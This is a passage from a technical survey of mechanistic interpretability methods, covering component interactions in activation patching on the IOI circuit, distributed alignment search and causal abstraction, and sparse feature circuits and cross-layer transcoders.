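The S-Inhibition and Induction heads show the opposite pattern. They influence where the Name Movers attend, but the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for the Name Movers to copy. Restoring head 8.6 alone therefore has almost no effect, but corrupting it in a clean run does more damage than corrupting any other head.

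### Interactions within a set

When a researcher patches several components together, there are also interactions among them. For a set $C$, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues expand the joint noising effect as

$$E(C) = \sum_{i \in C} E(i) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \ge 2}} X(T)$$

where $E(i)$ is the effect of noising component $i$ alone, and $X(T)$ is what the group $T$ adds beyond the effects of all its smaller groups. For a pair, this is $X(i,j) = E(\{i,j\}) - E(i) - E(j)$. The IOI circuit's 26 heads have 325 such pair terms, besides the terms for larger groups.

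The sign of a pair term means the opposite of the sign of the interaction inside a single patch. For the two switches, the pair term is +1 if the output is their maximum, where turning one off makes the other matter more, and −1 if the output is their product, where turning one off makes the other matter less.

On Greater-Than, ablating the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, so the pair term is +0.216 and the two MLPs partly back each other up. For IOI, Gong and colleagues report a stronger example:

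| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 Backup Name Movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the effects are nearly additive. The interaction is large only when both groups are missing, and the joint effect is then almost twice the sum of the single effects.

Interactions also explain why ablating all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the circuit's 26 heads lowers it by 4.75, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44, so the interaction between the two groups was about −2.5. The outside heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the output towards the wrong name, and removing them raises the logit difference by 1.08. A faithfulness test keeps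 the circuit intact, so it would show only that the outside heads help.

A pair term can be positive even when neither component backs up the other. Without S-Inhibition head 8.6, for example, the effect of Negative Name Mover 10.7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62. The pair term is positive here because the negative head does less harm.

The "backup" label can also be misleading. When the Name Movers are ablated, head 10.2's effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2's switches from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (+0.24). But the effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 barely change, although Wang and colleagues also classed them as Backup Name Movers. They chose the backups by measuring direct effects after knocking out the Name Movers, and a large direct effect does not show that a head's total effect has grown.

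### Ablating a known part first

Conditional Co-Ablation (CoAx) looks for backups by removing a known set of components and checking which others become more important. The researcher has to supply the known set.

Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single components in the intact model can be insufficient. For switches that are either on or off, max($a$, $b$) equals $a + (1-a)b$. When $a$ is on, the slope with respect to $b$ is zero, and so is the effect of turning $b$ off. Neither measurement can distinguish $b$ from a component with no connection to the output, even though the slope is 1 when $a$ is off.

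Let $\Delta_u$ be the change in the model's logits when the researcher removes component $u$ from the intact model, and $\Delta_{u|S}$ the change when the known set $S$ is already missing. The CoAx score is

$$\text{CoAx}(u) = V(\Delta_{u|S}) - V(\Delta_u), \qquad V(\Delta) = \sum_i p_i\,(\Delta_i - \bar{\Delta})^2$$

averaged over prompts. Here $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$, and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change weighted by these probabilities. $V$ is thus a variance, and it ignores any change that shifts all logits equally and so leaves the probabilities alone. The underlying difference $\Delta_{u|S} - \Delta_u$ includes every interaction between $u$ and members of $S$, from pairs upwards, without measuring them separately. For the 141 heads other than the Name Movers, the method takes 283 runs over the prompts once the clean outputs are available. Testing every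 pair of a candidate and a Name Mover would take 567 and miss the larger groups.

To evaluate the method, Gong and colleagues measured the probability that a score ranks a random Backup Name Mover above a random head of any other kind. They computed three kinds of score in the intact model and again without the Name Movers, then took the difference.

| Score | Intact model | Name Movers removed | Difference |
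|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop, from AtP\* | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Exact removal | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Gradient estimates do almost as well as exact removal, so the approach is practical when there are too many components to test individually. But the known set must be the right one. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the result fell to about 0.40, which is worse than chance.

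In another test, they removed the Name Movers and froze the eight heads with the highest CoAx scores at their original outputs, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight documented backups and 0.27 when they froze random heads. The selected heads therefore contribute to the repair, although only four are on Wang and colleagues' list.

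The IOI backups are not completely dormant, so other methods can find them too. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the Name Movers scored 0.93 without any ablation. CoAx's advantage is also less clear on other models. Gong and colleagues removed four Induction heads in each of eight other models, then used several methods to choose ten more heads to remove. CoAx's choices did more damage than random ones in all eight, but GradDrop scores from the intact model did slightly better than CoAx on average, and ordinary single ablation did better in three models.

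### Searching for the largest joint effect

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, need no known set. They look for the group of at most $S$ components whose replacement changes a chosen metric $\ell$ the most. Their algorithm, PGB-CT, learns a mask in which 1 means fully replaced and 0 means untouched, the reverse of the masks used to find circuits. It minimises

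$$\frac{1}{1+\ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$$

The first term falls as the joint effect grows. Its form keeps the gradients manageable when the metric is a ratio with no upper limit. The second term penalises large groups, and the third is largest at $m_i = 0.5$, so it pushes each value towards 0 or 1. Both penalties grow during training, which stops when no more than $S$ components have values above 0.5.

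Yan and colleagues tested the algorithm on gender bias, where $\ell$ is the proportional change in the probability of an anti-stereotypical continuation relative to that of a stereotypical one. In GPT-2 medium, replacing the 10% of heads with the largest single effects gave a change of 0.191 on one dataset. A greedy search reached 0.208 and PGB-CT 0.203. The greedy search took almost six hours, PGB-CT 1.6 minutes and the single-effect ranking 2.8 minutes.

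For attention heads in the GPT-2 models and Qwen3-1.7B, searching for a joint effect did only modestly better than the simple ranking. The results for Llama-3.2-1B varied much more. With 10% of its heads, the simple ranking did better on the same dataset (0.450 against 0.366), but with 40%, PGB-CT reached 2.449 and the simple ranking only 0.366. On a second dataset, PGB-CT did much better at every size (0.752 against 0.279 with 10% of the heads). The gains were also large for MLP neurons, where PGB-CT's joint effect kept growing with the number of neurons after the simple ranking's had levelled off. Yan and colleagues also ran the algorithm on LLaMA-13B with whole MLP blocks as components, and it selected eight heads and two MLP blocks for a different task.

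Gradient descent may not find the group of components whose replacement changes the metric most. Even if it does, the group could have a large joint effect either because its members compensate for one another or because each matters separately.

### Witnesses and JuntaLearner

In a standard example of a backup from the philosophy of causation, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to make no difference. But her throw does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. A fact held fixed in this way is called a witness.

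Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues apply this idea to noising. After patching a set $M$, they can pin some later components $W$ to their clean values, so that these cannot compensate:

$$E(M; W) = Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean},\ M \text{ corrupted},\ W \text{ pinned})$$

Under ordinary noising of the IOI circuit, the Backup Name Movers as a group had an effect of 0.74 and the Name Movers only 0.14. Averaging over different choices of witnesses raised the Name Movers' effect to 1.16 and lowered the backups' to 0.60. Patching a head together with its backup can also reveal the redundancy, because the backup cannot then compensate.

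JuntaLearner learns which sets are worth patching:

1. Give each attention head a score of 0, and start with a large set size $k$.
2. Add random noise to the scores and select the $k$ highest heads. Repeat this to get several sets.
3. For each set, optionally choose some later heads at random as witnesses.
4. Patch each set on a batch of prompt pairs, pin its witnesses, and measure the joint effect.
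5. Adjust the scores by gradient descent, so that sets with large effects become more likely.
6. Move to a smaller $k$ when the top of the ranking settles or the steps for that size run out.
7. At the end, rank the heads by the gradients recorded throughout training, after rescaling each step and limiting the influence of unusually large values.

On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the set sizes were 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7. Large sets can reveal heads that matter only in combination, and smaller sets help separate the important heads from the rest. The patches in step 4 are all-or-nothing, but the gradients in step 5 come from a smooth approximation of the selection. The final ranking does not use the learned scores because Adam's rescaling largely removes differences in the size of the effects.

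The table compares rankings of heads on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each number is a circuit recognition score averaged over the fifteen task-model pairs. The other methods rank heads by signed scores, from most helpful to most harmful.

| Ranking | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each task and measure | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
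| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising of single heads | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is almost tied with exact noising, even though exact noising tests each head separately. The first row has an advantage because Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues chose its settings from 24 to 76 options per combination, using the same scores that the table reports.

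JuntaLearner's clearest benefit is its speed on large models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, it trained in 14 to 16 minutes, while exact noising took 97 minutes. Its running time depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts, but not on the number of candidate heads. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact noising.

The results support testing sets of heads more than they support using witnesses. A statistical model fitted to the training runs predicted that starting with large sets would improve all three measures on all three models, compared with training on single heads. Pinning all the witnesses lowered every measure on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it raised net but lowered faithfulness and kill. None of the settings in the table's second row pin any witnesses. One likely reason witnesses helped less is that a large set often contains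 both a head and its backup, which leaves less for a witness to reveal.

### Interactions as results

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues argue against removing the interaction and ranking components by their pure effects, even if the interaction distorts noising scores. Noising puts all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads of the IOI circuit in the top 26, while the pure effect puts only head 5.5 there. Making the prompts more similar, by swapping the two names in the corrupted prompt, nearly eliminates interactions, but all four Induction heads then drop out of the top 26 even under noising.

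They recommend reporting the interaction as a result in its own right, as epidemiologists do. In one study, alcohol increased the risk of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* for younger people and reduced it for older ones, a difference that an average effect would hide. In a language model, a large interaction is similarly a sign that a component's importance depends on the prompts, and that a ranking of single effects may miss groups of components that matter together.

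A researcher who has already noised every attention head in GPT-2 small needs only one more sweep to denoise them, which raises the total from 144 to 288 patched runs per prompt pair. Together, the two sweeps show how strongly each head depends on the rest of the model, but not which other heads are responsible. Testing every pair of heads would take another 10,296 runs per prompt pair and would still miss interactions among larger groups.

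Interpreting the numbers also requires knowing something about what the components do. In the IOI circuit, heads with the same role tend to have similar interactions, but researchers already knew those roles from earlier experiments that knocked out whole groups of heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues caution that components in other models and tasks may not have such distinct roles. If many components share a function, each interaction mixes several relationships and is much harder to interpret.

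## Locating a hypothesised variable inside activations

A ranking of attention heads shows which ones matter for an answer, but not what information they carry. To find out, a researcher can hypothesise an algorithm that the network follows, such as "find the repeated name, then give the other one", and then look for where the network stores each intermediate result.

### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. The researcher pairs each variable $X$ in the algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ with a site $\Pi$ in the network $\mathcal{M}$, and takes two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. Both systems run on the base, except that $X$ and $\Pi$ take the values they have on the source. The pairing is correct if

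$$\mathcal{M}\big(b \mid \text{do}(\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(s))\big) = \mathcal{A}\big(b \mid \text{do}(X \leftarrow X(s))\big)$$

for every base and source. The left side is activation patching, and the researcher can work out the right side from the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop a general theory that also covers interventions with values that no input produces.

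For the earlier network that adds three numbers, the hypothesis is that a certain group of neurons stores the partial sum $a+b$. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, the base is 1, 3, 5 and the source is 4, 5, 6. Swapping in the source's partial sum, 4 + 5 = 9, should change the answer from 9 to 9 + 5 = 14.

If patching the neurons also gives 14, this pair supports the hypothesis. An output of 9 would suggest that the group plays no part in the calculation, and 15 would suggest that it stores the complete answer. An output of 12 would fit a group that stores only $a$ (4 + 3 + 5) or one that stores $b+c$ (1 + 11). With the source 4, 3, 6, the test could not distinguish a group that stores $a+b$ from one that stores only $a$, because both would give 12.

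Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after a swap. Ten thousand inputs make 100 million pairs, so researchers estimate IIA from a sample. With 1,000 random pairs, an IIA of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.01. A score of 1 on all pairs means the algorithm predicts the effect of every swap. Trained networks rarely reach this, so researchers use an approximate form of causal abstraction, in which IIA measures how often the algorithm predicts the effect correctly. A wrong hypothesis can score about 0.5 on a task with two equally common answers.

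### From sets of neurons to rotations

A layer with 4,096 neurons has $2^{4096}$, or about $10^{1233}$, subsets of neurons that could encode a hypothesised variable, and an exhaustive search would have to cover every layer and token position. Even that search could fail, because a variable may be spread across neurons that also carry other variables.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a two-neuron network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$", where 1 means true and 0 means false:

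$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. With base input (0, 1) and source input (1, 1), replacing the base's value of $x_1$ with the source's should change the output to "true". But copying $h_1$ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". Neither neuron stores $x_1$ by itself, but the combination $0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2$ equals $x_1$. Swapping the value along that direction raises the sum to 1.88, and the output becomes "true".

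Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent. It learns an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the activation space without stretching it:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$ for the variable.
2. Draw a base and a source, and work out the algorithm's answer after the swap.
3. Rotate both activations, copy the first $k$ coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate back.
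4. Finish the run and measure how far the network's output is from the algorithm's answer.
5. Adjust $R$ to reduce this difference, and return to step 2.

If $P$ is the matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero, the patched activation in step 3 is

$$h' = R^{\top}\big(P R\,h_s + (I - P) R\,h_b\big)$$

The network's weights stay fixed, as in mask learning, but the training target comes from the hypothesised algorithm instead of the intact model.

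Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that labels two pairs of objects "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They hypothesised that the network first computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while a search through groups of neurons reached only 0.60. A different hypothesis, that the network stores the first object and does everything else in one step, scored about 0.5 everywhere.

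A perfect score can still mislead about what a site contains. In BERT, DAS found a perfect match for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second rotation split this representation almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. BERT had therefore stored the two words at that site rather than their relation, which later layers could compute from them. The same check failed to split the smaller network's representation of equality, which suggests that this network had computed the relation.

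### Boundless DAS and the price-tagging test

DAS does not determine $k$. For a 1,024-dimensional activation, a complete search would train a separate rotation for every size from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. Each variable takes up the rotated coordinates between two learned boundaries, $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$. The share of coordinate $i$ that comes from the source is

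$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Training gradually lowers $\beta$, which makes the boundaries sharper. With boundaries at 0 and 10, coordinate 12 has a share of 0.27 when $\beta = 2$ and practically zero when $\beta = 0.2$. For the final test, the method rounds every share to 0 or 1.

Wu and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained to follow instructions. The prompt gives a lower and an upper price limit and an amount, and Alpaca must answer "Yes" if the amount lies between the limits and "No" otherwise. It was right 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

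| Algorithm | Variable to locate | Highest IIA | Score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits as one variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

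For example, suppose the base has limits of \$2 and \$7 and an amount of \$1, so the answer is "No". In the source, the amount is above the lower limit. Copying that fact into the base should change the answer to "Yes", because \$1 is also below \$7.

The results favour the two boundary algorithms, which are compatible because the first contains one of the second's two variables. The low scores for the other two algorithms are weaker evidence, because the search covered only the token positions from the amount onwards, while the limits come earlier in the prompt. If later heads read the limits directly from those earlier positions, the search would miss that representation. Each score in the table is also the highest across many layers and positions, after choosing the best of three training runs.

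Tests on new prompts make the positive result more convincing. A rotation learned for limits of \$5.49 and \$8.49 reached an IIA of 0.95 with limits of \$2.51 and \$5.51. In other tests, the IIA stayed at 0.83 when Wu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". They also ran the search on an untrained model of the same size. Its IIA reached up to 0.69, compared with 0.66 for always giving the most common answer, and fell to zero in all the tests on changed prompts.

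Boundless DAS still leaves the choice of layer and token position to the researcher. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to find the relevant token positions and directions for a concept in Llama3-8B. The method achieved the best results at the time on RAVEL, a benchmark for separating concepts within activations. Sun and colleagues also tried to limit the risk that such a powerful search would insert new information into the model instead of finding what was already there.

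MIB, the benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods, has a separate track for locating variables. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best on this track and that sparse features learned without a hypothesis did no better than individual neurons. DAS has an advantage because it trains on the algorithm's answers.

The method remained in use in 2026. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses it to test whether separate variables for numbers and units affect a model's comparisons. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses both versions to study how models keep track of pronouns. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares grammar across languages by learning single directions in the residual stream.

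### Dormant pathways

DAS looks for a direction that changes the output in the right way when patched. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that the model may not use this direction in a normal run. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + h_3$$

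The third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output but is always zero. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output, but here that unit has not changed. The patch instead writes part of the difference in the disconnected unit into the dormant one.

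MLPs in transformers have a lot of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP reduces 3,072 neuron activations to a 768-dimensional output, so at least three-quarters of the neuron space has no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a variable in the IOI task that records which of the two names comes first. They searched at the last token in layer 8, between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers. The next table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference and how often it achieved its aim of making the model choose the wrong name. A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name.

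| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching all the MLP's neurons did not produce the intended change, but patching a single direction in their activations removed almost half the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part, which cannot influence the output alone, was removed. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch activated a dormant pathway. They regard the direction in the residual stream as a genuine representation of name order.

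Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test would also reject the small network's third unit, which everyone agrees is genuine. After they remove the disconnected part of that unit's direction, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. However, they get 1.8 because they leave the remaining vector shorter than length one. If it is rescaled to length one, as in Makelov and colleagues' procedure, the patch gives 5 again. The suspicious direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network.

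The reply is stronger on the IOI results. Wu and colleagues argue that an IIA of 4% in the MLP means DAS failed to find the variable there, and that a large relative fall in the logit difference need not change any answers. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so a component is important if patching it consistently removes almost half the logit difference, even if this rarely changes the answer alone.

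Wu and colleagues' own search found the same location. IIA was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. No single head in that layer scored above zero, and the two S-Inhibition heads there, 8.6 and 8.10, together scored less than 20%. The variable therefore seems to be spread across many heads.

The two groups also disagree about what counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues regard these directions as facts about the geometry of the network's representations. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole component containing it is still useful to a researcher who wants to know what the model does in a normal run. If the direction has a large effect and the component has none, either the direction is dormant or another part of the component normally cancels its effect.

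### Unrestricted maps

DAS uses only rotations, so it assumes that each variable lies along straight directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that without such a restriction, almost any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for swaps between values that inputs actually produce.

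The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that some activation in each layer can produce each possible answer. Under the first assumption, a complex enough map can identify the input from its activation and calculate the algorithm's variable from that input. Under the second, the map can translate the result of any swap into an activation that gives the required answer. The map can therefore perform all the computation that the network is hypothesised to perform.

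Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps. Their algorithm for IOI has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order in both parts of the sentence. With a flexible nonlinear map, its IIA reached 100% in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model. The nonlinear maps also made variables harder to locate. In the network that compares pairs of objects, the IIA of rotations dropped sharply by the third layer, while nonlinear maps scored close to 1 in every layer.

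The proof does not guarantee that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. The nonlinear map's IIA on IOI was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training data. Testing on new inputs can therefore expose a map that has memorised its examples, as it did for the untrained model in the Alpaca study, but it does not show which class of maps is right. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they recommend balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled rule for doing so.

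### What the researcher must supply

Before the search starts, the researcher must supply the algorithm, the pairs of inputs with the algorithm's counterfactual answers, and the class of maps.

A poor choice of data can make the hypothesis trivial. In another of Makelov and colleagues' experiments, DAS used a single pair of facts to learn a direction that would make the model give the source's answer. Wu and colleagues point out that this fits an algorithm that just returns the source's answer, and that any model giving that answer fits it too. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

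The algorithm is harder to choose. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call the way researchers propose candidates "highly ad hoc" and note that for complex tasks it is often unclear how to write one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several algorithms can fit the same small network, so a high IIA doesn't guarantee that the network implements the proposed algorithm.

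An intermediate score can at least help improve a hypothesis. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to compute "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each of the three conditions is true half the time. Their first hypothesis had only one variable, the final answer, and DAS found an early site for it with an IIA of 0.78. They then looked for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs could exchange values at this site with the predicted results in both directions.

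In the group Li and colleagues found, "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was almost always false, so the answer depended only on $o_3$. This suggests that the site carries $o_3$ rather than the final answer. Such a site would give the wrong result only when $o_3$ is false in the source and "$o_1$ and $o_2$" differs between the two inputs. This happens for 3 pairs in 16, so the expected IIA is 0.81, close to the measured score. They then added "$o_1$ and $o_2$" to the hypothesis as a variable, and DAS found a site where it scored nearly perfectly. Repeating the procedure on an earlier site for this variable showed that $o_1$ was the next missing part.

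## Tracing sparse features through a replacement model

Distributed alignment search tests variables that the researcher has already proposed. To discover a mechanism nobody has guessed, researchers want components whose meaning they can infer from the text that activates them. Attention heads and neurons are rarely suitable because each usually responds in many unrelated contexts.

A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts using directions 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, projecting the activations onto its direction gives 1 and projecting them onto each of the other two gives −0.5, so ignoring negative values identifies the right concept. But each neuron still responds to at least two of the three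 concepts.

### Sparse feature circuits

A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each direction $v_i$ is a sparse feature, $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this input, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Training penalises the size of the error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero. The autoencoder learns which directions recur in the activations. Mueller and colleagues class it as a correlational method, so showing that the model uses a feature requires an intervention.

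In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained 19 autoencoders on Pythia-70M, one for the embeddings and three for each of its six layers. Each autoencoder has 64 features per activation dimension, for a total of about 620,000 features. Most are zero on any given prompt, but an average of about 1,900 are active per token. These form 1.7 million pairs at a single token, so measuring every edge exactly is infeasible.

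Marks and colleagues treat each feature strength and each error vector as a component of the model. They estimate its effect with integrated gradients, because attribution patching gave estimates that were too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream. For most edges from an upstream component $u$ to a downstream component $d$, they multiply two gradients by the change in $u$:

$$\hat{I}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,\big(u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

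where $m$ is the output metric. The circuit consists of the components and edges whose estimated effects exceed two thresholds that the researcher chooses.

On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, feature circuits with fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's behaviour, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 to account for half of it. This comparison favours the features because an error vector counts as one component although it contains 512 numbers, and removing the residual stream's error vectors severely damaged the circuits. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, since the earliest layers mostly handle particular words and the test sentences used different ones. Their "neurons" include individual coordinates of the residual stream, which are not neurons in the usual sense.

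They examined in detail the circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". To keep the circuit small enough to label by hand, they raised the threshold until 86 components remained. The labels suggest that some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause between the subject and its verb, and others promote the matching verb form. The circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

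People did find the features easier to interpret than neurons. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Components rated | Neurons | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| 30 most important for agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| 30 most important for a profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Mueller and colleagues doubt whether anyone can yet measure interpretability reliably. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem with a practical test. They trained the profession classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. They then inspected the 67 features in its circuit and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the classifier's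 agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but does not simplify the computation that produced it. The effect of one feature on another still passes through the MLPs between them, whose response changes with the input. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so the transcoder's features can take the MLP's place.

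Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, use cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

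Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ contains the feature activations and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had an average error of 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. The largest for Haiku had an average error of 21.7%, with 235 active. The researchers estimate that, on one H100 GPU, training a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open model, would take about 210 hours, and training one with 5 million for the 9-billion-parameter version would take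 about 3,800 hours.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder produces a complete replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than average because it included only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement whose predictions differ this often cannot directly explain the original.

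### Exact effects within a frozen replacement

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the transcoder's error at every layer and token as a fixed vector, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run. As a result, the local model produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error vectors supply whatever the features miss, so this match is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for the given input.

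The advantage of freezing is that features now affect each other linearly. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total strength of all paths from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum $h_t$ is the input of $t$ before its threshold. One backward pass from $t$ gives the weights of all its incoming edges. The gradient has no approximation error here because everything it passes through is linear.

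Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 0.9 from a "capital" feature and −0.4 from an error vector, for a total input of 2.5. If its threshold is 1, removing "Texas" lowers the input to 0.5 and switches the feature off, so its activation falls by 2.5 instead of 2.0. The edge weights therefore add up exactly to the feature's input, but they do not always equal the effect of removing a feature, even inside the replacement model.

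### Pruning and grouping

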